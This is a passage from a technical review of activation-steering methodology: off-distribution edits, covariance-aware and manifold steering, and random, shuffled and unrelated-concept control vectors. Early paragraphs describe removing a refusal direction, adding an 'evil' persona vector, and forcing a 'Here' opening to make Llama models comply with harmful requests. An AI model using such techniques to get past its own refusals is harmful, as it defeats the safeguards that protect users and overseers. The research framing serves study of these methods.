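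The proof assumes that no token position holds the same token in every prompt of a contrast set. This is false for chat models, whose templates start every prompt identically, but it probably doesn't affect the conclusion. A bigger gap is that the proof uses real numbers, while computers store a limited number of digits. A site with 4,096 coordinates of 16 bits each has 2^65,536 possible values, and there are more possible prompts than that once prompts reach 4,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000. Counting alone therefore can't rule out a match in a real model. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that their theory leaves out this kind of rounding, though they got similar experimental results with a model they compressed to 4-bit weights.

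Those experiments looked for matching prompts in three models of about a billion parameters or fewer. The researchers either removed a refusal direction, so that the model answered harmful requests, or added an "evil" persona vector, and tested ten prompts for each. Their main search method goes through the prompt one position at a time, trying every token in the vocabulary until one produces a matching activation. It recovered the original prompts from unedited activations but failed at the first token on steered ones. When they instead took the closest token at each position, they mostly recovered the original prompt, and the model responded to it as usual.

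They also tried prompts that might produce the steered behaviour. After 32 to 64 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers, the Llama model often stopped refusing, but its activations were farther from the steered ones than with no examples. When they told it to copy the steered answer, it did so word for word, but the activations still did not match. Automatic prompt optimisation failed, as did training up to 15 "soft" tokens, which need not correspond to any word.

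These failures are weaker evidence than they seem. The first position has no earlier text, so it has at most one natural activation per vocabulary token, and almost any edited activation would match none of them. The many-example prompts changed the activations in many ways unrelated to refusal, so total distance could grow even if the component along the refusal direction moved to its steered value. Measuring that component separately would have been a better test.

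Mishra and colleagues conclude that steering results alone do not show what a user could achieve through prompts, which seems right as a point about security. Steering and prompting may or may not give similar results, and they can produce the same behaviour through different activations. Forcing Llama-3-8B-Instruct to begin its answer with "Here" raised its compliance with harmful requests from 4% to 93%, close to the 99% that steering achieved. A version of the model with extra safety training completely resisted this forced opening but complied with 91% of requests under steering.

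Exact unreachability is of little use in assessing claims about internal states, because almost every edit produces an unreachable activation. Adding the invented fear vector does so at norm 16, but also at norm 0.0016, where nobody would expect the later layers to respond unusually. The average of two natural activations is almost surely unreachable too. Later layers compute continuous functions, so they process an activation very close to a natural one in nearly the same way as the natural one. Mishra and colleagues leave the question of closeness to future work, but attribution depends on how close the edited activation is to natural ones and in which directions it differs from them.

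### Patches that leave the natural region

An edited activation can be off-distribution even if every value in it comes from a natural activation. Grant and colleagues prove this for patches that replace some coordinates of an activation and keep the others. Suppose the activations for one class of inputs fill a disc of radius r centred at c. If the source activation is c + (r, 0) and the target is c + (0, r), both on the edge, then copying the source's first coordinate into the target gives c + (r, r). This point is √2·r from the centre, so it lies outside the disc.

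This is the worst case for a single patch within a disc. If activations filled the disc uniformly, about one random patch in ten would land outside it. A patch between two points in a convex shape can land outside the shape unless it is a box with sides parallel to the coordinate axes, because only in such a box can each coordinate vary independently of the others.

Grant and colleagues also measured divergence for three common methods, all on Llama-type models. One added a difference of means to change which entity the model associated with which attribute. Another replaced activations with their reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder. The third was distributed alignment search, which learns a rotation of the activation space so that some of the rotated coordinates carry a chosen variable, then patches only those coordinates. With each method, the earth mover's distance between edited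 and natural activations was larger than the distance between natural samples. This was true even of the sparse autoencoder, although reconstruction isn't supposed to change anything. Grant and colleagues stress that divergence alone does not make any of the methods invalid.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Whether divergence matters depends on what later layers do with it. It is harmless to a layer with weight matrix W if the unnatural part n of the activation satisfies Wn = 0, since then W(h + n) = Wh. More generally, Grant and colleagues define a behavioural null space for any later computation ψ and set of activations X:

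N(ψ, X) = {n : ψ(x + n) = ψ(x) for every x in X}

An edit can produce an unnatural activation without changing the output. Suppose a variable affects the output only through its sign, and its value is 2 on one prompt and 9 on another. Swapping the two values may create a combination that never occurs naturally, but the output stays the same because both values are positive.

Divergence is pernicious when it switches on a hidden pathway, meaning a downstream computation that is silent on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues build a small network in which this happens. It has four inputs and three units, each of which outputs zero if its total is negative:

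unit 1 = 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5
unit 2 = h₂ − 0.5
unit 3 = h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄

The network answers A if the outputs sum to more than zero, and B otherwise. Subtracting the mean of the two natural B activations from the mean of the two natural A activations gives (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this vector to either B activation changes the answer to A.

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
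|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B, edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B, edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

The edit succeeds on the first B activation only through unit 3, which no natural activation switches on. An experimenter who checked only the answers would conclude that the vector carries whatever normally makes the network answer A. On the second B activation, the edit works through unit 1, which natural A activations do switch on.

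Grant and colleagues point out that the network's answer stops changing if the edited activation is first projected onto the region between the two natural A activations, and they take this to confirm that divergence caused the effect. The arithmetic supports a weaker conclusion. Both edited activations project to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the mean of class A, which the network classifies as B. The projection therefore removes the effects through both unit 1 and unit 3. In this network, a point midway between two natural activations isn't itself natural in any sense relevant to the next layer's computation.

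An edit can also have effects that appear only in untested contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third answer, C, and an extra context input. The edit looks safe at lower context values, but at higher ones the activity in unit 3 makes the network answer C, which no natural activation would produce at those values.

They suggest a practical test for whether the unnatural part of an edit is harmless. The experimenter projects the edited activation onto the flat surface through its natural neighbours and treats the remainder, n, as the unnatural part. The experimenter then adds n to many natural activations and checks whether the output changes by more than some tolerance. The test can miss effects that appear only in contexts outside the test set, or only when n is combined with the rest of the edit.

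Whether a departure from natural activations is harmless also depends on the claim being made. A hidden pathway would undermine the claim that the model's usual response to frightening text causes the refusals, but not the claim that the invented vector changes behaviour. A small distance at the edited layer doesn't rule out a hidden pathway, so later layers need to be tested separately.

### Training an edit to match natural activations

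When an experimenter learns an edit by optimisation, as in distributed alignment search, it is possible to penalise divergence during training. Grant and colleagues use a counterfactual latent loss for this. For each edited activation ĥ, they collect natural activations from inputs where every variable already has the value that the edit is meant to produce. The average of these, h_CL, is the target:

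L_CL = ½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h_CL)

They add this loss, weighted by ε, to the usual loss, which rewards only the intended behaviour. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, small values of ε reduced the earth mover's distance without making the edits less accurate.

In a synthetic task with ten classes, they used the loss by itself and applied it only to the coordinates that carried the two variables. The earth mover's distance along those coordinates was 0.007, compared with 0.032 for the behavioural loss, and accuracy stayed above 99% with both losses. The edits also transferred better to classes outside the training set. Across 30 training runs, the distance during training accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on the new classes.

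The target requires the experimenter to know which variables the model is tracking and what values they should take. This is realistic for an arithmetic puzzle but harder for fear. Matched prompts offer a rough substitute. For each neutral sentence in the invented experiment, the activation on its frightening partner could serve as the target, although that activation would also carry urgency. Grant and colleagues say that a smaller divergence lowers the risk of hidden pathways but doesn't eliminate it.

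### Replacing a component instead of zeroing it

Mean ablation avoids the unnatural zeros that ordinary ablation can create. It sets the component h·v̂ to m, its average over a reference set of prompts:

h′ = h − (h·v̂ − m)v̂

If a component always lies between 25 and 35, with a mean of 30, replacing it with its mean moves it by at most 5, while setting it to zero moves it by about 30. Resampled ablation replaces it with its value on a randomly chosen prompt, so the inserted value is always one the model has produced.

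Zeroing the component tests what happens without it, whereas mean ablation and resampling test what happens when it carries no information about the current prompt. If every prompt in the invented experiment were somewhat frightening, mean ablation would leave an average amount of fear in place, so the model might keep declining gambles. The mean may also be unnatural. If half the prompts gave 25 and half gave 35, the mean would be 30, which no prompt gave. Resampling avoids that problem but adds noise, so each prompt needs several draws. The inserted value may still not fit the rest of the activation, as with the patches that leave the disc.

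### Using the covariance of activations

Nguyen and colleagues use covariance to design the edit itself. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, fix the norm of the activation and the cosine it should have with the steering direction. Among all the activations x that meet both conditions, their method, COAST, looks for the one that minimises

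(x − h)ᵀ M (x − h)

where M is the average of hhᵀ over reference text. If activations have a mean of zero, M is their covariance matrix.

COAST's weighting is the reverse of Mahalanobis distance, which uses Σ⁻¹, so it doesn't ensure that the edit stays close to natural activations. COAST penalizes movement more in directions where activations vary a lot, on the theory that many of the model's features use those directions and that disturbing them harms unrelated abilities. In the two-axis example, a step of 10 has a penalty of 10,000 along the high-variance axis and 100 along the low-variance axis, so the method favors the low-variance axis, where the step is ten standard deviations.

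Suppose the steering direction d lies halfway between the two axes, and the edit has to move the activation by 10 along d. Leaving aside the constraint on the norm, three ways of doing so compare as follows:

| Rule for choosing the edit | Edit | Mahalanobis length |
|---|---|---|
| Add 10d | (7.1, 7.1) | 7.1 |
| Minimise δᵀΣδ, as COAST does | (0.1, 14.0) | 14.0 |
| Minimise δᵀΣ⁻¹δ | (14.0, 0.1) | 1.4 |

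For a required movement a along d, the rule in the last row gives δ = aΣd/(dᵀΣd). This edit moves the activation the way natural activations tend to move when they change along d. It is less specific as a result, because it also changes everything that normally varies with the target. If frightening prompts are usually urgent, the most natural edit for fear also adds urgency, and an experimenter who wants to separate the two has to accept a less natural edit.

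COAST performed about as well as a simple rotation that preserves the norm. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, averaged over steering strengths, the model complied with 54.8% of harmful requests under COAST and 52.7% under the rotation, with benchmark accuracy of 60.4% and 60.1%. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the rotation did slightly better on both measures. COAST's advantage over plain vector addition was much larger, up to 20 percentage points of accuracy at the same compliance rate. Nguyen and colleagues also report that their measure of collateral damage correlated with accuracy more strongly than −0.9 on each of six benchmarks. But the data points came from different steering strengths, and stronger steering would raise the damage and lower the accuracy even if the weighting by M contributed nothing.

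Constraints on an edit can also remove its intended effect. In *Don't Lose Focus*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) steered the query vectors that determine which tokens a model attends to, rather than the residual stream. They removed the part of the steering vector that would shift attention on ordinary tasks. This protected the model's other abilities, but the steering largely stopped working even when they removed only the directions behind 20% of the variance. Evidently, the steering worked through much the same directions that they wanted to protect.

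A simpler constraint limits the component along the steering vector to a set range, as *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) does. If the experimenter takes the range from natural activations, the edit can't push that component beyond what real prompts produce, though its combination with other components may still be unusual. Other methods match whole populations of activations. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2026) trains an edit so that activations from one set of inputs, such as toxic text, resemble those from another. Its loss applies a one-dimensional earth mover's distance to each coordinate separately, so the correlations between coordinates can still be wrong.

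### Steering along a curve

If natural activations lie on a curve, an edit can follow it. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested this on questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They took activations from layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B, reduced them to 64 dimensions, and averaged those that shared an answer. A smooth curve through the seven averages formed a loop with the days in order. They built similar curves for months, letters and ages.

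They then replaced the model's activation with points along a path from one average to another, for instance from Tuesday to Friday. Some paths followed the curve, and others were the straight lines that a difference of means would trace. Along the curve, the model's answer moved through the days in between. Along the straight line, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours, and near the midpoint unrelated words sometimes became likelier than any single day. Wurgaft and colleagues measured how far the output probabilities strayed from those of the unedited model, summed along each path:

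| Task | Along the curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar contrast when a model predicts numbers from a distribution and the researchers try to shift its mean from 300 to 700.

Both paths begin and end at the same averages, so a straight-line edit produces a natural activation at full strength but unnatural ones at partial strength. A smaller edit can therefore be less natural than a larger one. On the invented ring, for example, half of the step between opposite points lands in the empty centre. This complicates the advice to begin with the smallest edit, and the experimenter should measure the distance from natural activations at every strength.

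The method needs a concept whose values and their order are known, and enough labelled prompts for each value to compute an average. Days of the week and months meet these conditions. No one has mapped a comparable curve for fear, and drawing one through prompts sorted by how frightening they seem would assume part of what the experiment is meant to establish.

### Projecting edits onto a model of activations

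Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, used data to learn the shape of the region that natural activations occupy, without assuming a curve or an ellipsoid. They trained a diffusion model, the kind of network used in many image generators, on one billion activations from the middle layer of a Llama model processing web text. The diffusion model learns to turn random noise into realistic activations by removing the noise in small steps.

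One method corrects an edit by adding the steering vector as usual, blending the result half and half with noise, and using a diffusion model to remove the noise in 20 steps. The noise blurs the details that make the activation unnatural, and the diffusion model fills in plausible ones. If enough of the steering vector survives, the corrected activation still expresses the concept. At equal scores for the intended concept, the corrected edits gave more fluent text, both for sparse autoencoder features and for persona vectors. The correction helped most when the steering vector was at least as long as the activation, which is far larger than an ordinary difference between prompts.

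Luo and colleagues checked the diffusion model with the Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of two populations. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the distance from natural activations was 5.93 for generated activations and 6.91 for sparse autoencoder reconstructions, while two natural samples were 2.60 apart. The generated activations were closer to natural ones than the reconstructions were, but still distinguishable from them. For the 1-billion-parameter model, the corresponding distances were 0.53, 1.99 and 0.22.

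The longest training run took 5.6 days on one high-end chip, and each layer would normally need its own diffusion model. The correction also loses information. When Luo and colleagues applied it to unedited activations, the language model's prediction loss rose by 0.05, compared with 0.20 for the sparse autoencoder. The correction also treats each token separately, so an activation can be typical of web text but wrong for the sentence it appears in. Luo and colleagues suggest that the diffusion model's error could be used to flag unusual activations, which would give a fifth distance measure, but they do not test this.

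The main difficulty for attribution is that the correction changes the edit in ways the experimenter did not choose. The diffusion model might turn the invented fear vector into an activation typical of horror fiction, which contains much besides fear. Any comparison vector would need the same correction, or a difference between the two could come from the diffusion model instead of the steering direction.

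## Choosing comparison vectors

How large or unusual an edit is doesn't determine whether it works for the reason its label suggests. To find out, the experimenter adds other vectors in place of the steering vector and measures the same behaviour. Each of these comparison vectors shares only some of the steering vector's properties, and which ones it shares determines which rival explanation it tests.

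| Comparison vector | What it shares with the steering vector | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic random | Norm | Almost any edit of this size has the effect |
| Covariance-matched random | Norm, and the directions in which activations usually vary | Almost any edit of this size has the effect if it moves activations in ways they often move |
| Shuffled labels | Norm, prompts and method of construction | The prompts or the method produce the effect, whatever the labels |
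| Unrelated concept | Norm, method, and some meaningful content | Adding almost any concept has the effect |
| Reversed | Norm, and the line it lies on | The effect is the same in both directions |
| Suspected confound projected out | Everything except the confound | The confound produces the effect |

### Isotropic random vectors

To make an isotropic random vector, the experimenter draws every coordinate independently from the same normal distribution and rescales the result to the norm of the steering vector. All directions are then equally likely. Raj drew 20 such vectors for each of 109 combinations of model, behaviour, layer and coefficient. The steering vectors had an average effect of 0.124, while the random vectors averaged between −0.001 and 0.004 in each of the four models, so norm alone does not explain Raj's results.

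Failing this test counts heavily against a steering vector, but passing it is easy. With 4,096 coordinates, a random vector of norm 16 typically has a component of only 0.25 along the fear direction or any other direction the model uses. Even if 50 separate directions affected the choice between gambles, the random vector's combined component along them would be only about 1.8. Most of the vector would lie along directions that may have little effect on later layers. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) measured the cosines between 320 isotropic vectors and a steering vector in Qwen3-14B and found a standard deviation of 0.014.

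In an appendix to the 2023 paper that introduced Activation Addition, Turner and colleagues ran an early test of this kind. They generated random vectors with the same norm at each token position as their "Anger" minus "Calm" vector and added them to GPT-2-XL. At a coefficient of 1, the completions looked much the same as without steering. At 10, the coefficient at which the anger vector worked, the random vectors noticeably changed the text but left it about as coherent as before. This is surprising because the norm of the edit was nearly ten times that of the activation.

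Turner and colleagues also compared the model's next-token predictions with and without each vector, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The anger vector changed the predictions less than the random one did, which they took as a sign that its effects were more targeted. That may be right, but the KL divergence measures total change, and the appendix gives no anger score for the randomly steered text. The comparison is therefore a more direct test of how well the model tolerates noise than of whether anger is specific to the vector. They also tried a vector made from a string of random typing, which disrupted the text. A vector derived from the model's own activations can evidently do more damage than random numbers of comparable size.

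### Random vectors with the covariance of activations

A stronger opponent moves activations in the directions in which they usually vary. The experimenter can draw one as follows:

1. Record activations at the edited layer and positions on a few thousand prompts like those in the experiment, leaving out the first token.
2. Compute their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, and find a matrix L such that LLᵀ = Σ.
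3. Draw two vectors, z₁ and z₂, of independent standard normal numbers, and form two synthetic activations, x₁ = μ + Lz₁ and x₂ = μ + Lz₂.
4. Subtract one from the other and rescale the difference to the norm of the steering vector:

r = ‖αv‖ · (x₁ − x₂)/‖x₁ − x₂‖

The mean cancels in the subtraction. One can also avoid computing the covariance matrix by multiplying each recorded activation's deviation from the mean by a separate random normal number and summing the results, which gives vectors with the covariance of the sample. Neither method requires inverting the covariance matrix, so both need fewer activations than Mahalanobis distance does.

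If a few directions account for most of the variance, the draws will mostly point along them. In an extreme case, 200 draws would amount to one vector and its reverse, each repeated about 100 times. The experimenter should therefore check the cosine similarities between draws.

This recipe comes from a dispute about sparse autoencoders (SAEs). *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological* (Gurnee, 2024) reports that replacing GPT-2 activations with their SAE reconstructions changed the model's predictions, measured by KL divergence, two to four and a half times as much as moving the activations the same distance in a random direction. This suggested that SAEs were losing something especially important to the model. The post also raised the possibility that isotropic random vectors were a bad baseline, because activations vary much more in some directions than in others.

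Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, tested that possibility on about two million tokens. Covariance-matched vectors changed the predictions more than isotropic ones did, and their effect was generally closer to that of the SAE errors. At layer 6 the two effects were nearly the same for most of the SAEs, though the match varied a lot between layers. Every group of SAE features they tested influenced the output more than isotropic vectors did, but only some influenced it more than covariance-matched vectors.

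A baseline can also have too large an effect if it partly erases the current activation. An earlier study matched the covariance but moved each activation h towards a randomly generated one, along x_random − h, which includes −h. Lee and Heimersheim found that such edits had larger effects than edits along the difference between two other activations. Once they removed this problem, using real activations instead of synthetic ones made little difference. A steering vector is fixed in advance and doesn't subtract the current activation, so its comparison vectors shouldn't subtract it either.

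Later research has not settled how realistic a baseline needs to be. *Decomposing the Dark Matter* studied SAE error, and *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found that matching more SAE feature statistics made synthetic activations behave more like real ones. But the synthetic activations lacked the plateaus around real ones, where small edits barely change the output. Covariance matching therefore removes one known weakness of isotropic vectors, but it does not make a random vector equivalent to a natural change. Many steering studies still use only isotropic vectors.

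### Matching the effect on later computation

Two vectors of equal norm can disturb later layers by very different amounts. If the steering vector disturbs them more, it might change the behaviour more without being any more specific. Luo, Liang and Xuan therefore match vectors by how much they change the model's predictions on unrelated prompts. For a small edit cv, with v of length one, the average KL divergence κ and the change in a behaviour score s are approximately

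κ ≈ ½c² vᵀFv and Δs ≈ c v·∇s

where F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the output responds to a small step in each direction, and ∇s is the gradient of the score. Solving the first equation for c and substituting it into the second gives

Δs ≈ √(2κ) · (v·∇s)/√(vᵀFv)

At a fixed κ, a vector scores well only if it changes the chosen behaviour a lot relative to everything else it changes, whereas at a fixed norm it can also score well by having a large overall effect.

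Matching on output alone can make the random vector too large. Suppose the invented fear vector causes a KL divergence of 0.10 on unrelated prompts, while a random vector of norm 16 causes 0.004. Since the divergence grows roughly with the square of the edit's length, the random vector would have to be five times as long to match. Its norm would then be 80, as large as the activation itself, and it would dilute the information about the gamble. The quadratic approximation may also fail at that size. The experimenter should therefore run two comparisons, one at equal norm and one at equal disturbance. Covariance-matched vectors help because they usually need less rescaling.

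The prompts used for matching must not include the gambles, or the calibration could remove the difference the experiment is meant to measure. Raj matched random vectors to within 10% of the steering vector's KL divergence, using 48 prompts about other behaviours. The search succeeded for about 95% of vectors overall but for only 82% in Mistral. The matched vectors' average effect stayed between 0.000 and 0.014. Vectors can also be matched by how far the edit has moved the activation by some later layer, a measure that doesn't depend on the output vocabulary.

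### Shuffled labels

A difference-of-means vector might owe its effect to the prompts or the method of construction. To test this, the experimenter rebuilds it after randomly swapping the "fearful" and "neutral" labels within each pair. If d_i is the difference within pair i, the shuffled vector is

v_shuf = (1/n) Σ ε_i d_i

where each ε_i is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The differences partly cancel, so the result is usually shorter than the original and needs rescaling.

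Shuffling the labels often leaves much of the original vector in place. The three invented pairs from the start had differences of (5, 3), (4, 1) and (3, 2), with a mean of (4, 2), the fear vector. Swapping the labels of the last pair gives a vector along (6, 2), whose cosine with the fear vector is 0.99. Of the eight possible labellings, four give a vector with a cosine of at least 0.89 with the fear vector, and the other four give the reverses of those vectors.

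More pairs don't necessarily solve this. Luo, Liang and Xuan show that the standard deviation of the cosine is approximately

A = rms(d_i·u)/rms(‖d_i‖)

where u is the direction of the original vector and rms is the root-mean-square over pairs. The number of pairs drops out, because shuffling shrinks the component along u and the length of the whole vector at the same rate. A is large when each pair's difference lies mostly along the shared direction, so a cleaner set of pairs gives a worse control. Across 21 combinations of model, layer and behaviour, the standard deviation was never below 0.44.

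Their main experiment used a difference-of-means vector against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. They measured how far each vector shifted the logit difference towards the non-sycophantic answer, after matching all vectors for KL divergence. The steering vector's effect was 4.23. They drew 320 vectors of each kind, including random ones confined to the eight directions in which activations vary most:

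| Comparison vectors | 95th percentile of effect | Draws at or above 4.23 | Standard deviation of cosine with steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.014 |
| Eight main directions | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.34 |
| Shuffled labels | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.58 |

All four shuffled vectors that had a larger effect than the steering vector had cosines above 0.80 with it. Because they were so similar to it, they are only weak evidence that some other concept would work as well. Vectors with cosines of only about 0.30 are stronger evidence against specificity, since they produced 73% of the steering vector's effect on average. Even the isotropic vectors averaged 1.12, about a quarter of the steering vector's effect.

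Averaging the effects of shuffled vectors can hide the problem, because forward and backward copies of the steering vector cancel out. Raj's shuffled vectors had average effects near zero, but the steering vector's effect exceeded the 97.5th percentile of the shuffled set in only 79 of 109 settings, compared with 105 when the comparison set was isotropic vectors. The experimenter should report the full distribution of effects and each shuffled vector's cosine similarity with the steering vector.

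Swapping the labels in exactly half the pairs removes any difference that all the pairs share. However, the original labelling swaps no pairs, so it isn't one of these balanced labellings, and comparing it with them isn't an exact permutation test. Shuffling also can't detect a confound that follows the labels. If the frightening sentences are also the urgent ones, swapping labels scrambles fear and urgency together.

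### Vectors for unrelated concepts

Vectors for other concepts test whether the model would react in the same way to any meaningful addition. The experimenter builds them by the same method as the fear vector, from the same number of pairs and at the same layer and token positions, then rescales them to the same norm. In the invented experiment, they might contrast formal with informal text, past with future events, or cooking with gardening. It is best to choose these concepts before seeing any results, and to put those closely related to fear, such as danger and urgency, in a separate group. If a danger vector produced the same effect as the fear vector, that would suggest the effect needs a different label, while the same result from a cooking vector would suggest that the effect depends little on which concept is added.

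Zhao (2026), in *Depth-Aware Activation Steering via Attention Residuals*, steered a small Qwen model towards a concise persona and reported that vectors for other personas retained 94–99% of the effect. Those percentages are ratios of raw scores, and the score for concise style was already about 0.66 without steering. The concise vector raised it to 0.704, the "honest" vector to 0.687 and the "skeptical" vector to 0.675, so the honest and skeptical vectors produced roughly 60% and 35% of the concise vector's increase. By Zhao's calculation, a random vector would have retained 93% of the effect, though it didn't raise the score.

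The overlap is still considerable. Zhao attributes it to a component the vectors share because they all came from written persona descriptions. Each vector was the activation on a single description, with no contrasting text subtracted, so whatever the descriptions had in common remained. This type of comparison can reveal this component, whereas a comparison with isotropic vectors can't.

### The reversed vector and the vector without a confound

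Subtracting the steering vector is the cheapest comparison, and it matches the original in norm and in how much activations vary along it. Write Δ(v) for the change in behaviour when adding v. The experimenter can split the effect into a part that changes sign with the vector and a part that doesn't:

signed part = ½[Δ(v) − Δ(−v)]
unsigned part = ½[Δ(v) + Δ(−v)]

Suppose adding the invented vector raised the share of declined gambles from 30% to 55%, and subtracting it lowered the share from 30% to 21%. The changes would be +25 and −9 points. The signed part, half the difference between them, would be 17 points, and the unsigned part, their average, would be 8. General disruption could account for those 8 points, although the share also has less room to fall than to rise.

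Luo, Liang and Xuan's vector had an effect of +4.23 when applied forwards and −3.90 when reversed, so reversing it produced an opposite effect of almost the same size. Raj's refusal vectors did worse in free-form answers, where the average refusal score was 2.62 without steering, 2.25 with a negative coefficient and 2.51 with a positive one. Adding the refusal vector therefore did not increase refusal.

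An effect that reverses when the vector is reversed rules out many kinds of disruption as the cause, but not the other explanations. A vector that directly favours the word "No" would favour "Yes" when reversed, and a vector that partly represents urgency would make the model less urgent.

If the experimenter suspects a particular confound, it is possible to project it out. With û for an urgency direction scaled to length one, the remaining vector is

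v_rest = v − (v·û)û

In the invented table, fear and urgency are separate coordinates and the vector points along (4, 2). At norm 16, it has 14.3 units of fear and 7.2 of urgency. The experimenter would test each part separately and compare the fear part with the full vector scaled down to norm 14.3, because shortening a vector may itself weaken the effect. If the fear part still produces the effect and the urgency part doesn't, urgency is an unlikely explanation.

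In a real model, the urgency direction has to come from pairs that differ in urgency without differing in fear, such as "The sale ends tonight" and "The sale ends in spring". If the urgent sentences are also slightly frightening, the projection will remove some fear too, and a weaker effect will be hard to interpret. The projection also can't remove confounds that the experimenter hasn't thought of, or stop later layers from computing urgency from what remains.

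### Ranking the vector and choosing the number of draws

A rank-based p-value states how unusual the steering vector's effect is among the comparison vectors. If k of B comparison vectors have an effect at least as large, then

p = (k + 1)/(B + 1)

The formula counts the steering vector as one of the B + 1 candidates. If the steering vector were no different from the others, it would be equally likely to have any rank, so a p-value of 0.05 or less would occur at most 5% of the time. The experimenter must test all vectors on the same prompts and must not have used those prompts to tune the steering vector's layer or strength.

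Suppose a fear vector raises the share of declined gambles by 25 percentage points. The experimenter draws 200 random vectors of norm 16, and none raises the share by that much, so the p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005. The experimenter then tries vectors for 20 unrelated concepts, and six raise the share by at least 25 points, so the p-value against these vectors is 7/21, or about 0.33.

The result gives no good reason to name fear as the cause, because six of the unrelated concepts, nearly a third, make the model decline at least as many gambles as the fear vector does. The fear vector does make the model decline more gambles, and a typical random edit of the same size does not. The experimenter should check which six concepts matched it. If they all involve loss or failure, they were less unrelated to fear than intended, and the vector may carry a broader concept of things going wrong.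 If they have nothing in common, this model may become cautious when any concept is added while it decides.

With B comparison vectors, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 vectors and reaching 0.01 takes at least 99. Testing against several kinds of vector requires more draws of each kind, because the p-values must be corrected for multiple tests. Luo, Liang and Xuan began with 100 draws of each of three kinds, but after correction their smallest possible p-value was 3/101, or about 0.03. They needed a value below 0.01, so they increased the number of draws to 320 of each kind. Four of the shuffled vectors beat their steering vector, for a p-value of 5/321, or 0.016, so the steering vector failed that comparison. Raj used 20 draws of each kind and treated the ranks as descriptive.

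Comparing against a single random vector gives a p-value of at least one half, however many prompts the experimenter runs. Running more prompts makes the estimate of that vector's effect more precise but doesn't measure how much the effect varies between random vectors, so a confidence interval computed over prompts omits that variation.

A few random vectors may be enough to estimate the average effect of a random edit. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) used five. In its original answer format, the steering vectors' average standardised advantage stayed between 4.84 and 5.06 whichever of the five was the baseline. But five vectors are too few to show that a steering vector is unusual at any conventional significance threshold, because the smallest possible p-value is 1/6.

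For random vectors, 200 draws are usually practical when the experiment measures only answer probabilities. Unrelated concepts are harder to collect, and 20 give a rough estimate. With six matches in 20, the true proportion could plausibly be between about 12% and 54%, if the 20 are representative of some wider set. The p-value also depends on which concepts are on the list, because there is no natural population of concepts to sample from at random.

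### An equal-norm comparison in two models

Shih and colleagues' work on task vectors shows why different kinds of comparison vector are necessary. They gave each model ten worked examples of a task, shuffled the answers so that the examples no longer demonstrated it, and added a vector meant to restore the task. Qwen2.5-7B's task was to turn present-tense verbs into the past tense, and Llama-3.1-8B's was to translate English into Spanish. They tested each model on 64 new prompts.

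They scored each edit by how far it moved the model towards the correct answer. For each prompt i, they took the log probability of the correct answer minus that of a fixed wrong answer, and computed the change Δ_i caused by the edit. They also computed the change G_i from a reference patch, which replaced the final token's activation with its value from the correctly demonstrated prompt, at the edited layer and every later one. The score is the ratio of the averages:

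E = mean(Δ_i)/mean(G_i)

A score of 0 means no average improvement, 1 means the same improvement as the reference patch, and scores can exceed 1. A negative score means movement towards the wrong answer. The reference patch gained 4.41 natural-log units in Qwen and 2.64 in Llama. The task vector's score of 0.824 in Llama therefore corresponds to a gain of about 2.2, which multiplies the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one roughly ninefold.

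They rescaled four comparison vectors to the norm of the task vector. The brackets give 95% intervals over prompts:

| Vector | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Intended task | 0.544 [0.384, 0.720] | 0.824 [0.596, 1.084] |
| Same prompt, correct minus shuffled activation | 0.612 [0.391, 0.856] | −0.101 [−0.325, 0.094] |
| Average of that difference over other prompts | 0.613 [0.332, 0.933] | 0.085 [−0.085, 0.244] |
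| Different task | 0.665 [0.505, 0.841] | −0.028 [−0.269, 0.192] |
| Random | 0.175 [0.090, 0.270] | −0.316 [−0.501, −0.174] |

In Llama, only the intended vector worked. In Qwen, all three structured alternatives did about as well as the intended vector, and the intervals overlap too much to rank them. An experimenter who had used only the random vector as a comparison in Qwen would have seen 0.544 against 0.175 and might have called the effect specific.

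Among the alternatives, only the vector for a different task undermines the claim that the effect is specific to the intended task. The two differences between correct and shuffled activations also concern the intended task, so their success in Qwen is compatible with a task-specific effect. In Llama, the poor result for the same-prompt difference suggests that the task vector does not work by exaggerating the change that a proper demonstration would cause.

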